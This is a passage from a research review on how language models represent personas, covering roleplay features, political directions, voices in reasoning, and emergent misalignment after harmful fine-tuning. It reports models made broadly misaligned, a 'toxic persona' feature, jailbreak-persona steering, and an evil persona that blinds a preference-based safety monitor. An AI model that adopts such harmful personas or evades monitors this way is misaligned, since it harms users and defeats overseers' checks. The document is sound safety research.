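We can't tell from the distance between two personas what they have in common. Danilov and colleagues studied what personas share in Gemma 3 4B, using the sparse autoencoder features that had passed their filters. They counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half of its highest average in any setting. The last row of the table shows the same rule applied individually to the Assistant and each of the four roleplay characters.

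| Number of features present in | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Roleplay and story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Assistant and each roleplay character | 24 | 20 | 9 |

Roleplay characters share many features with the Assistant, while characters in stories share very few. The speakers also become more different in later layers. Each speaker has 53% to 58% of the selected features at layer 9, but only 26% to 35% at layer 22. By layer 17, features for particular characters have also appeared, such as hard work and a gritty tone for the janitor and childlike speech for the dog.

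Some of the shared features seem to belong to the Assistant's character. One makes the model validate the user's emotions, and it was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all five speakers. Another represents being a language model made by Google, and it was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the roleplay character. In stories, features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples, with one exception at layer 9.

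However, the dataset makes some of this overlap likely. In two thirds of the roleplay prompts, the user's message is identical to one in the Assistant prompts, and only the system prompt differs. The story prompts are entirely different. Danilov and colleagues read many of the features at the tokens just after the user's message, so the message alone could produce some of the overlap. An emotional message also calls for sympathy whether the character is a teacher, a talking dog or an AI. Danilov and colleagues repeated the study in Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of autoencoders and found the same contrast, with 27 to 45 features shared between Assistant and roleplay and at most 4 between Assistant and story. The contrast is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but they reused the same prompts, so the shared messages could still explain some of it. A cleaner test would put the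 same character in both a roleplay and a story, but no character in their dataset appears in both.

One of the main differences between roleplay and the Assistant is shared across characters. Danilov and colleagues identified two features at layer 9 as parts of what they call Immersive Simulation Mode. The first was active in 91% to 100% of roleplay samples, depending on the character, and in every story the user had requested, but in fewer than 8% of Assistant samples. Subtracting both features made the model sound like an assistant describing a character, while adding them made it speak more fully as the character.

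This mode can appear without a request for roleplay. The second feature was active in up to 23% of the Assistant's replies to users who expressed stress, and some replies in this mode contained stage directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature was never active in the Assistant's first reply, but it reached its roleplay level by the fourth turn of an emotional conversation.

This affects how researchers should compute a direction for a harmful character. If they subtract the Assistant's average from the character's, whatever the two share equally cancels out, so steering with the difference should mostly leave the shared core alone. But the difference will also include the immersive mode, so steering against it would weaken every roleplay character along with the harmful one. Comparing the harmful character with harmless ones that the model plays just as fully would give a more selective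 direction. None of the four characters in this study was harmful, so it didn't test that comparison.

The features that distinguish characters aren't exclusive to them either. Danilov and colleagues steered the Assistant with features for tone, such as a childlike tone, and 94% to 100% of these features had a consistent effect, depending on the layer. But a dog persona and a toddler persona could share the same childlike tone, so removing it would affect more than one persona.

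### Political directions

Some perspectives, such as the two sides of a political debate, aren't tied to a character. Tam's partisan direction came from a trained classifier and ranks about 94% of pairs of tweets correctly. A direction computed as a simple difference of averages at the same layer ranked only 71.5% correctly.

Tam takes this gap as further evidence that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. It may, but the gap alone doesn't show this, because each result comes from a single direction. A difference of averages can be a poor detector even if one good direction exists. For example, suppose the two parties' averages differ by 1 along each of two dimensions, and tweets within each party vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the first and 5 along the second. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the difference of averages, which weights both dimensions equally,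 correctly ranks a pair of tweets, one from each party, about 61% of the time. A classifier learns to give little weight to the noisy dimension and reaches about 92%.

A sparse autoencoder that Tam trained on this layer gives better evidence that the partisan direction has several components. Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party, five were active almost entirely on one party's tweets. One Democratic feature was about voting rights, and a Republican one covered the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. Another of the ten was active on angry rhetoric from both parties. So the partisan direction looks like a weighted mixture of talking points that an engineer might be able to adjust separately.

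A single left–right line can also combine views that don't belong together. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, which is known as far right but has left-leaning economic policies. Using 970 news headlines, they had GPT-4o write opposing statements on economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. They computed separate directions from these statements in eight open models.

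At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. At layer 28 the cosine was −0.17. From layer 8 alone, the model seems to barely distinguish the two positions, so a result on distinctness applies only to the layer where it was measured. The overlap at layer 8 might also have little to do with politics, since GPT-4o could have used similar phrasing in both sets of statements.

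Hu and colleagues' directions can also be used to identify the leaning of new statements. Classifiers trained on the separate dimensions did this with an average accuracy of 92% to 96%, depending on the model, although these figures use the best layer for each. The classifiers remained accurate on statements from political questionnaires, where a classifier trained on a single left–right axis did worse.

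There is less evidence that steering can control the model's answers. Hu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B while it answered a question about whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. The left-wing direction made its answer more critical and the right-wing direction made it more supportive, but stronger steering made the text less coherent. In another example, steering to the right made "negative" a likely answer to a question about taxing the rich, but the last two layers replaced it with the beginning of a refusal to take sides. Steering can therefore change a model's internal state without changing what the user reads.

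*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steered selected attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, and reported consistent political shifts in several languages and across paraphrased prompts. This consistency makes it less likely that such edits depend on particular English phrases. But a shift in political answers is little evidence of whether the edits affect only the targeted views.

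### The same concept under different personas

The methods described so far assume that a direction means the same thing whichever persona the model has adopted. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) tested this assumption, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used a one-sentence system prompt to make the model respond as an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. For comparison, they ran it with no system prompt and as a "helpful AI assistant". In each condition, they recorded the activations for 9,493 common words at layer 24 of 32. They also built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of opposite words.

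With no system prompt, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" had almost no correlation with its position between "good" and "bad" (0.02). With the helpful assistant prompt, the correlation was 0.21. Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), while under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79).

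The axes changed too. The direction from conservative to liberal had a cosine of 0.39 with the direction from bad to good under the liberal persona, and −0.47 under the conservative persona. Some changes were less predictable. For example, "collective" was aligned with "good" under the liberal persona (0.29) but nearly perpendicular to it under the conservative one.

These changes resemble differences between real political communities. Kozlowski and colleagues trained word embeddings separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two sets had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between personas in eight language models. The persona differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between language models.

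Still, most of the geometry stays the same under either persona. For example, "lawyer" remains close to "attorney". The size of the effect also depends on which tokens are measured. Kozlowski and colleagues read the activations at the last token of prompts such as "What does this word mean to you?", when the model is about to answer, so some of the change may reflect preparation for a partisan answer rather than a different representation of the word. When they averaged over every token after the system prompt, the pattern was almost the same (a correlation of 0.95), but the differences were about half as large.

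They then tested whether the changed geometry predicts what steering does. In one of their tests, they would push the model along soft–hard while it decided whether a word was more "good" or "bad". The measured outcome was

L = log P(good) − log P(bad)

where P is the probability that the model gives each answer. If "hard" is closer to "good" under one persona, a push towards "hard" should raise L more under that persona. Kozlowski and colleagues call this side effect a spillover. They measured it for all 1,056 ordered pairs of different axes, using pushes equal to 33% of the activation's length and 1,000 words. The table shows how well the cosines between axes predicted the spillovers, as correlations.

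| Source of the cosines | Spillovers under the liberal persona | Spillovers under the conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

A persona's own geometry best predicts the spillover between axes, but the opposite persona's geometry also predicts it fairly well, so the two personas must share much of their structure. Where they differ, spillover tends to differ too: pairs of axes that aligned more closely under the liberal persona than under the conservative one also tended to have more spillover under the liberal persona (r = 0.69).

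The cosines from the same persona account for roughly 35% to 55% of the variation in spillovers. This is higher than the maximum of 23% that Ong and colleagues found for side effects on behaviour, perhaps because choosing between two words is much simpler than writing a whole response.

Suppose an engineer extracts a direction while the model is speaking as the Assistant, measures its side effects there, and then uses it to suppress a reckless adviser persona. The direction may still have its intended effect, but the side effects could differ from those the engineer measured. It is unclear how much of the intended effect would remain, because Kozlowski and colleagues excluded each axis's effect on its own rating. It would be safer to extract and test the direction under the persona the engineer wants to suppress, and then test it again on the Assistant.

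Detection can fail in a similar way. Kozlowski and colleagues trained classifiers for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, with no persona. The classifiers stayed accurate on new uncontroversial statements under both the liberal and conservative personas, although one fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. On controversial questions, however, their outputs shifted with the persona. Depending on the classifier, the median probability assigned to a conservative moral stance being acceptable was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

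Beckmann and Butlin describe a related result by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers. Under the default Assistant, its activation was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but under an evil persona it became high for phishing. A monitor that relies on the model's disapproval of its own output could therefore show nothing wrong while a harmful persona is active. The political results suggest that obvious falsehoods and obvious wrongs are safer to monitor than contested ones, but this may not extend to malicious personas, which might lack the ordinary morals that a politically conservative persona still has.

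### Points, bundles or a changed geometry

We can think of a persona as a point in a shared space, a bundle of features, or a change in how other concepts relate to one another. The first two views are compatible, because principal component analysis will combine dozens of features into a few components if they tend to be active together. In practice, it matters most whether an engineer can adjust the features one at a time. The results of Danilov and colleagues suggest that this is often possible for tone and subject matter.

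The third view conflicts with the simplest version of the first. Suppose that adopting a persona only added a fixed vector v to every activation at some layer. For any two words with activations h₁ and h₂, the difference would then be

(h₁ + v) − (h₂ + v) = h₁ − h₂

A persona must involve more than a fixed shift at the layer Kozlowski and colleagues studied. They built their axes by averaging differences between activations, and a fixed shift would cancel out of those differences. Every axis, and every cosine between two axes, would then be the same under both personas, but they weren't. Subtracting a fixed vector at that layer would also leave the axes unchanged, so it can't restore the original relations there.

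A fixed shift at an earlier layer could still cause these changes in the relations between words. Later layers aren't linear, so they can process the same word differently if something else in the activation has changed. The layer depths fit this explanation. Lu and colleagues built their map at the middle layer, and in Llama 3.1 8B the persona-specific geometry appears by about half depth and becomes stronger afterwards. One could test this by adding a persona's vector at the middle layer, with no persona in the prompt, and checking whether the relations between words change as they do with the prompt, but neither study did.

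Beckmann and Butlin call such a direction a gateway feature because it determines which of many existing computations the model uses. They also tested how a persona persists, using one conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually begun to claim that it was conscious. They moved the stored information from its earlier replies towards the Assistant, left the text unchanged, and asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that steering new tokens alone could leave traces of a persona in the information that the model retrieves from earlier ones.

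Straight directions may also be too simple a description of personas. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which used about 2,000 prompted personas, argues that their representations have a curved geometry and steers along the curve. If personas lie on a curved surface, steering in a straight line from one towards another could produce activations that belong to neither, just as the midpoint between two points on a circle lies inside the circle.

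Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the space may contain stable regions, which a model tends to enter and then does not easily leave. The evidence for this is mixed. Lu and colleagues predicted a model's position on the Assistant Axis fairly well from the latest user message alone (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). They concluded that this message matters more than the model's previous position, which does not fit well with regions that are hard to leave. The immersive feature in Llama 3.1 8B fits the idea somewhat better, because it took several turns to reach its full level even though the user was emotional from the first message.

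A prompted role may also change a model less deeply than a trained-in persona does. Beckmann and Butlin cite Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), who found that convincing historical roles left a model's representation of truth largely intact, while emergent misalignment changed it more broadly. They also cite Berczi and Kim (2026), who found that an assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, but a model in which the character has been induced more deeply does not. A direction computed from a prompted villain might therefore capture how the villain talks but miss what makes a trained-in persona harmful.

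## Do the voices in a model's reasoning have directions of their own?

A persona set by a prompt usually lasts for a whole answer, so researchers can average the activations over every token and attribute the result to that persona. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, may alternate between several perspectives within one response. For example, it might propose a solution in one passage and object to it in the next, without marking a change of speaker. Before looking for a direction for each voice, researchers have to determine whether there are separate voices and, if so, where each one starts and stops.

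### Counting voices in the text

Kim and colleagues counted perspective shifts in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and call this pattern a "society of thought". They also compared QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, with its instruction-tuned counterpart, using the same 8,262 problems and adjustments. The share of reasoning traces with perspective shifts was 38 percentage points higher for QwQ-32B, and the share with open conflict between perspectives was 29 points higher. In DeepSeek-R1, this behaviour was more common on harder problems, such as graduate-level science, than on simple logic.

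They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge to count the perspectives in each trace, describe the personality and expertise of each, and assign every word to one of them. In DeepSeek-R1's answer to a chemistry problem, the judge found five perspectives, including a "critical verifier" that it gave the lowest possible score for agreeableness and the highest for conscientiousness. In DeepSeek-V3's answer to the same problem, it found a single generalist. In general, the perspectives within a DeepSeek-R1 trace differed more in agreeableness and neuroticism than those within a DeepSeek-V3 trace, but less in conscientiousness.

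To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. Its estimates of the number of speakers also correlated strongly with the true number (0.86). This is good evidence that the judge can separate voices when there are several. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't measure how often the judge would find several voices when one person thinks aloud and writes things like "wait, that can't be right".

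The judge's labels are probably accurate enough to look for directions with. Suppose two voices speak equally often and have average activations a and b. If the judge mislabels 18% of each voice's words at random, the average for the words it gives to the first voice is 0.82a + 0.18b, and the average for the second is 0.18a + 0.82b. The difference between them is

0.64(a − b)

which is shorter than the true difference but points the same way. The errors may not be random, however. If the judge assigns every sentence that starts with "But" to the critic, the direction will partly represent the word "But". The judge also describes the voices afresh for each trace, so somebody would have to decide which of them are the same voice on different problems. Kim and colleagues did not compute a direction for each voice. Their steering experiment used a single feature connected with conversation in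 general.

### Steering with surprise

The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. For each of the 32,768 features in a sparse autoencoder at layer 15, Kim and colleagues had a language model look at about 50 passages in which the feature was active. They shortlisted features that were active mostly in conversations and near the start of sentences, and chose one that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!".

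They tested it on the Countdown game, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1% of 1,024 such problems without steering, 54.8% with the feature added at strength 10, and 23.8% with it subtracted at the same strength. The table compares these changes in accuracy with changes in the model's reasoning. The counts of shifts, conflicts and reconciliations are adjusted for the length of the trace.

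| Change from no steering | Feature added | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in percentage points | +27.7 | −3.3 |
| Perspective shifts per trace | +1.16 | −0.97 |
| Conflicts of perspective per trace | +1.06 | −1.35 |
| Reconciliations per trace | +0.42 | −0.05 |
| Checks of a result against the target per trace | +5.8 | −2.3 |

Adding and subtracting the feature changed the number of perspective shifts by similar amounts, but adding it raised accuracy about eight times as much as subtracting it lowered accuracy. The shifts alone therefore probably don't explain the gain. Part of it may come from extra checking, which also rose more than it fell, and part from persistence. In the example Kim and colleagues print, the unsteered model stops after a few lines and answers with an equation that uses numbers it wasn't given, while the steered model tries one combination after another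 until it finds one that works. The accuracy figures don't adjust for length, so they don't show whether the gain comes from better discussion or longer search.

The effect depends on which feature is steered. The researchers also steered with 300 random features that were relatively common in conversation and 300 that weren't, testing each on 16 problems. The conversational features raised accuracy by about 4 points more than the others, and the surprise feature did much better than either group. A feature's connection with conversation therefore helps a little on average, but most of the 27.7-point gain must come from something more specific to the surprise feature.

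Adding the surprise feature also activated about 316 more personality-related features and 391 more expertise-related features per reasoning trace, after adjusting for length. A language model had classified the features into these categories. The features that became more active included ones for informal expressions of confusion and for social interaction. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the perspectives inside the model became more diverse.

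The two categories, though, contain 5,455 and 15,436 features, or 64% of the autoencoder's total, so the increase would be stronger evidence if the other 11,877 features had stayed level. The researchers also measured the features at the same layer they steered, so the added vector could have activated some features directly if it was still present during measurement.

Even a real increase might reflect only the variety of the text. Kim and colleagues also recorded the features of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it read reasoning traces from several models, including DeepSeek-R1, whose traces it had not written. DeepSeek-R1's traces again activated the most varied personality and expertise features. Any model that reads a text with many tones and topics may represent them. This result supports what the judge found in the text, but it doesn't show that the model that wrote the text keeps a separate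 representation of each speaker.

### Changing speakers and choosing one

The surprise feature is best understood as a control for switching between voices. A direction for one voice should be active whenever that voice is speaking, but this feature is active on only 0.016% of tokens in ordinary text. Steering with a voice's direction should also give that voice a larger share of the answer, whereas steering with a switching control should make the speaker change more often without favouring any voice.

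A simple example shows the difference. Suppose an answer has 100 sentences and two voices, a proposer and a critic. After each sentence, the other voice takes over with some probability. The table shows the average results for long answers.

| | Proposer gives way | Critic gives way | Changes of speaker per 100 sentences | Critic's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5% | 5% | 5 | 50% |
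| More switching | 20% | 20% | 20 | 50% |
| Steering towards the critic | 20% | 5% | 8 | 80% |

Both kinds of steering increase the number of perspective shifts, so counting them can't distinguish the two kinds. We would need to know each voice's share of the text before and after steering. Kim and colleagues measured shifts, conflicts, variety and accuracy, but more switching could increase all of these whether or not any voice has its own direction.

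Changing how often a model switches between voices is a poor way to suppress a harmful one. In the same model, suppose the proposer is harmful and the critic is harmless. If steering lowers both switching probabilities from 5% to 1%, the harmful voice still produces half of the text on average, but many answers will come almost entirely from one voice. When that voice is the harmful one, the critic will rarely interrupt. Subtracting the surprise feature reduced conflicts of perspective, so it might have this effect in a model with a harmful voice, though none of the voices in this experiment was chosen for being harmful.

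### Subtracting a second look

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tried to suppress a more specific behaviour, "multi-perspective verification", in the same 8B model. They use the term to mean checking a conclusion with a different method or on particular cases. One speaker can do this alone, so the feature represents a reasoning strategy, not a persona.

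Fang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the last layer's activations and searched the features in two steps. The first step uses the matrix U, which converts the final activations into a score for each word in the vocabulary. If f is a feature's direction, fᵀU estimates how much the feature raises each word's score. They kept features whose ten most strongly raised words included at least two from a short list for the strategy, such as "another" and "approach". They then steered with each remaining feature and had a language model judge whether the strategy appeared more often.

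On problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a panel of three judge models rated 76% of the passages steered by adding the best feature as containing more verification than the unsteered ones. The figure was 48% for a vector computed from contrasting examples and 27% for raising the scores of the listed words. Fang and colleagues conclude from comparisons like the last one that their features represent more than keywords. They may, but an edit to the last layer has no later layers to pass through, so it can only change which word comes next. Any change in strategy then follows from the words chosen. A feature raises and lowers scores across the whole vocabulary, which may be enough to explain why it works better than a list of four words.

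Their test of negative steering was smaller. They subtracted the feature at every token while the model solved the 2024 AIME problems:

| | No steering | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications per response | 13 | 9 |
| Tokens per response | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 43.3% |

Fang and colleagues report this as a 30% reduction in the behaviour. But the responses were also shorter, and the rate per thousand tokens fell by only 19%, from about 0.93 to 0.75. The drop in accuracy is even less certain. The 2024 competition had 30 problems, and the two accuracies match 14 and 13 correct answers, so the difference may be a single problem. The experiment also had no matched random control for the subtraction. Fang and colleagues call it preliminary, and suggest that subtracting the feature throughout the reasoning may remove some useful checks along with the unnecessary ones.

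In this experiment, negative steering weakened the behaviour but left most of it in place, perhaps because other features also lead the model to check its work. Similarly, if adding a direction brings out a harmful voice, subtracting that direction might remove only part of the voice.

### What Noor believes and what is true

Voices in a debate often disagree about facts, so another approach is to look for what each party believes. In an early study, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) examined whether language models keep track of the beliefs of different people in a story. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains and labelled the statement from both Noor's point of view and that of an "oracle"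 who knows everything in the story.

| Noor sees the swap? | Statement | True according to Noor | True according to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

Across the four cases, neither the type of milk nor whether Noor saw the swap predicts her belief better than chance, so a classifier for her belief has to use a signal that combines the two.

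Zhu and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each attention head of Mistral 7B Instruct, using its activations x at the last token:

ŷ = σ(w·x + c)

Here ŷ is the estimated probability that the statement is true from one point of view, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and w is the direction the classifier learns. The classifier predicted the oracle's view accurately from many heads. It predicted the character's view no better than chance from most heads, but was right more than 80% of the time from a group in the middle layers. Some individual heads contained enough information to predict both views. So a model can represent two conflicting beliefs about the same fact at the same time, and a simple classifier can read them.

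The next experiment tested whether steering along these directions changes the model's answers about what the character believes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Mistral 7B and a second model, DeepSeek 7B. "Both" is the percentage of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Steering | Mistral: sees the change | Mistral: misses it | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: sees the change | DeepSeek: misses it | DeepSeek: both |
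|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "true for the oracle" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the oracle" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The character's belief could be read from its own direction, but steering along that direction gave almost no control. In Mistral, the most effective direction contrasted the character's belief with the oracle's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the oracle's view is so strong in these models that it overrides the character's unless the edit also weakens the oracle's. If voices in a debate behave the same way, steering towards one may achieve little without also steering away from its rival, and the result will depend on which rival the researchers choose.

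The two models also show why it matters to score both versions of a story. By answering more often that the character is wrong, a model could do better on stories in which the character misses the change, but it would do worse on stories in which the character sees it. DeepSeek's results fit this pattern. It gained 27 points on one version and lost 10 on the other, and the share of stories with both answers right hardly changed and was no higher than with a random direction. In Mistral, that share rose from 31% to 58%, so the edit seems to have improved how the model tracks beliefs. The direction also transferred somewhat to other tasks. For example, it raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting what an unaware character would do next from 30% to 40%.

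But these directions represent what a character in a story believes, and a model can represent a belief without taking on the perspective of the character who holds it. A harmful voice might also share all the factual beliefs of a harmless one and differ only in its goals. Probes for belief would then show no difference between the two.

### Training a debate into one model

Training could in principle give a model more stable voices than those that appear in its reasoning without it. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a single model on debates between several models. Five copies of a large model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over up to three rounds. Another model checks the final answers, and the researchers keep only reasoning that leads to a correct one. They favour cases in which a copy corrects an initial mistake after criticism.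 The dataset has about 342,000 questions and two million reasoning traces.

They use this material to train a smaller model in three ways. The simplest trains it to imitate the successful reasoning. A variation gives it several different correct solutions to the same problem. The most elaborate first trains a reward model to give higher scores to steps that fit the consensus of the debate, then uses reinforcement learning to train the smaller model to produce reasoning that scores well.

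Luo and colleagues report an average gain of 4.8% over the untrained single models, but the gain varies greatly by model. With training on debates about GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning method raised Gemma 7B's accuracy on that test from 51.1% to 63.1%. It raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy only from 88.2% to 89.1%, and imitation alone lowered it to 86.7%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from debate. In one comparison on GSM8K, a model trained on its own reasoning, without debate, improved by 0.99%, compared with 1.62% for the reinforcement learning method. Qwen3 8B also made small gains when the training answers came from copies that never read one another's work. The debates were between copies of Qwen3 32B or another large model, so a smaller model could learn from them just because the reasoning was better than its own.

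Luo and colleagues measured accuracy, how predictable correct reasoning was to the trained models, how closely answers matched reference texts, and how a judge model rated the reasoning, but they did not examine activations. The ratings for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 to 4.07 with the reinforcement learning method, so the trained model seems to have picked up a habit that is useful in debate. But their sample answer is a monologue that solves a problem about coloured eggs in four steps without any objection or change of mind, and they present the absence of repeated self-correction as an improvement.

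A more basic reason not to expect five directions in such a model is that the five debaters are copies of one model, differing only through chance and what they have read. If we averaged the activations of debater 1 and debater 2 over thousands of problems, the two averages should be almost the same, because nothing makes debater 1 consistently more sceptical or more reckless than debater 2. Training on their debates therefore can't teach the model a stable difference between them. Luo and colleagues also ran debates between five different models, which probably do have stable differences. Training on these debates raised accuracy by about 0.5 points for Qwen3 1.7B and by 1.9 to 2.7 points for Gemma 7B, but the training data still contained only successful reasoning.

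*MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) blends the debaters' views more directly. Two or more teacher models debate what a student model has just written. The student doesn't see the debate, but it learns to match the probabilities the teachers give each next token after debating, with more weight on teachers that report more confidence. With teachers of 14 and 8 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, this beat training with the better single teacher by 2.4% on tool-use tasks and by 3.7% on writing code.

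For code, the student's training minimises a weighted sum of its divergences from the teachers. If teacher k gives a token the probability pₖ and has weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1, the ideal student gives it a probability q proportional to

p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …

Suppose two teachers disagree about which of two tokens should come next, and each gives its own choice 90% and the other 10%. The ideal student gives each token 50%, and training doesn't require it to represent which teacher preferred which token. It might still do so if this helped it predict their preferences elsewhere, but better performance alone wouldn't show whether it does.

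The dialogues Kim and colleagues used for fine-tuning are better suited to finding separate voices. Each begins with descriptions of its personas, such as an extroverted mathematician and an analytical engineer, and then labels every turn with the speaker's number. Two to four personas discuss a Countdown problem and agree on an answer. After fine-tuning on 500 of these dialogues and 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 3B reached about 38% accuracy, compared with 28% with monologues. The gap was wider in Llama 3.2 3B after 150 steps, at 40% compared with 18%.

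The turns in these dialogues are labeled, so no judge would have to guess who is speaking. A researcher could write many dialogues with the same two personas, average the activations over each persona's turns, and test the difference between the two averages on new problems. The dialogues would need to vary which persona speaks first and which one is right, because otherwise the direction might represent turn order or correctness. Steering along the direction should then change how much of the discussion sounds like each persona, even if the number of turns stays the same.

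## What changes inside a model when a harmful persona is trained in?

Harmful fine-tuning data is much more uniform than a debate between copies of one model, where no speaker differs consistently from the others. Thousands of answers in the data could all have come from the same reckless adviser, and the fine-tuned model then behaves like that adviser on subjects the data never covered. This has two main explanations. Training may select a persona the original model could already represent, or it may build new mechanisms whose effects happen to spread to other subjects.

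In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf describes the first explanation as an inference about the author. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of it:

odds after = odds before × P(answer | reckless writer) / P(answer | careful writer)

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is a reckless writer start at 1 to 1,000, and each insecure program is twice as likely to come from a reckless writer as from a careful one. Ten programs multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to slightly better than even. The same writer also answers questions about medicine and politics, so those answers change too. If the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, a careful writer would also provide it, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay about the same. This fits the control in which Betley and colleagues had the user request the insecure code. Fine-tuning raises the probability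 of the training answers, which it can do by making the Assistant more reckless, but it doesn't literally calculate these odds.

In the second explanation, which Nadaf calls accumulation, training adjusts many weights to fit the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. Two predictions follow only from the first explanation, that training selects an existing persona. Researchers should be able to find that persona in the original model and use it to produce the harmful behaviour without further training, and models trained on different harmful data should all move towards it.

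### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. They first trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer. They used pretraining text because they suspected that the important representations form during pretraining. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in domains such as health, law and car maintenance, and on insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.

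This gave them 1,000 candidate features. They added each one to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. The features are numbered by their rank in the list of increases. Number 10 was the most effective, so some features that had increased more had less influence on the behaviour.

Feature 10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. It is also strongly active on jailbreaks in which the user tells the model to adopt a persona. Steering the original model with it produces answers in the style of a comically evil character, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

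The ten features have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal actions but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a satire feature did cause factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm and satire, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers, whereas training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. "The harmful persona" is therefore probably a mixture whose proportions depend on the training data, much like the prompted personas that Danilov and colleagues studied.

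The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is less surprising given that the researchers had looked for features that become more active in misaligned models. An experiment that mixed correct and incorrect training answers was more informative. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect, but the feature was already much more active at 5%. So the activations can change before a standard test detects any change in behaviour.

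Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning amplifies the misaligned ones because they make the bad training answers more likely. Their reinforcement learning experiments support this. When they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A reward contains far less information than thousands of written examples, so it more plausibly amplified a malicious persona the model already had than created a new one.

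However, comparing features can't show whether the harmful training also built something new. The method would find existing personas either way, because the autoencoder learned its features before that training. Anything new could appear only as a change in those old features, or not at all.

### Villains on the web

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, repeats the comparison in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Harmful fine-tuning increased features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and decreased features for refusal, empathy and the Assistant's identity. But most of the 200 features that increased most had no obvious connection to alignment, and how much a feature increased didn't predict its effect in steering.

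The team selected 126 features by their descriptions and steered with them, and about 20% caused misalignment. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The team also tested 50 features per model, chosen at random from those that had increased most. In the three smaller models, a random feature's highest misalignment rate averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for a selected feature.

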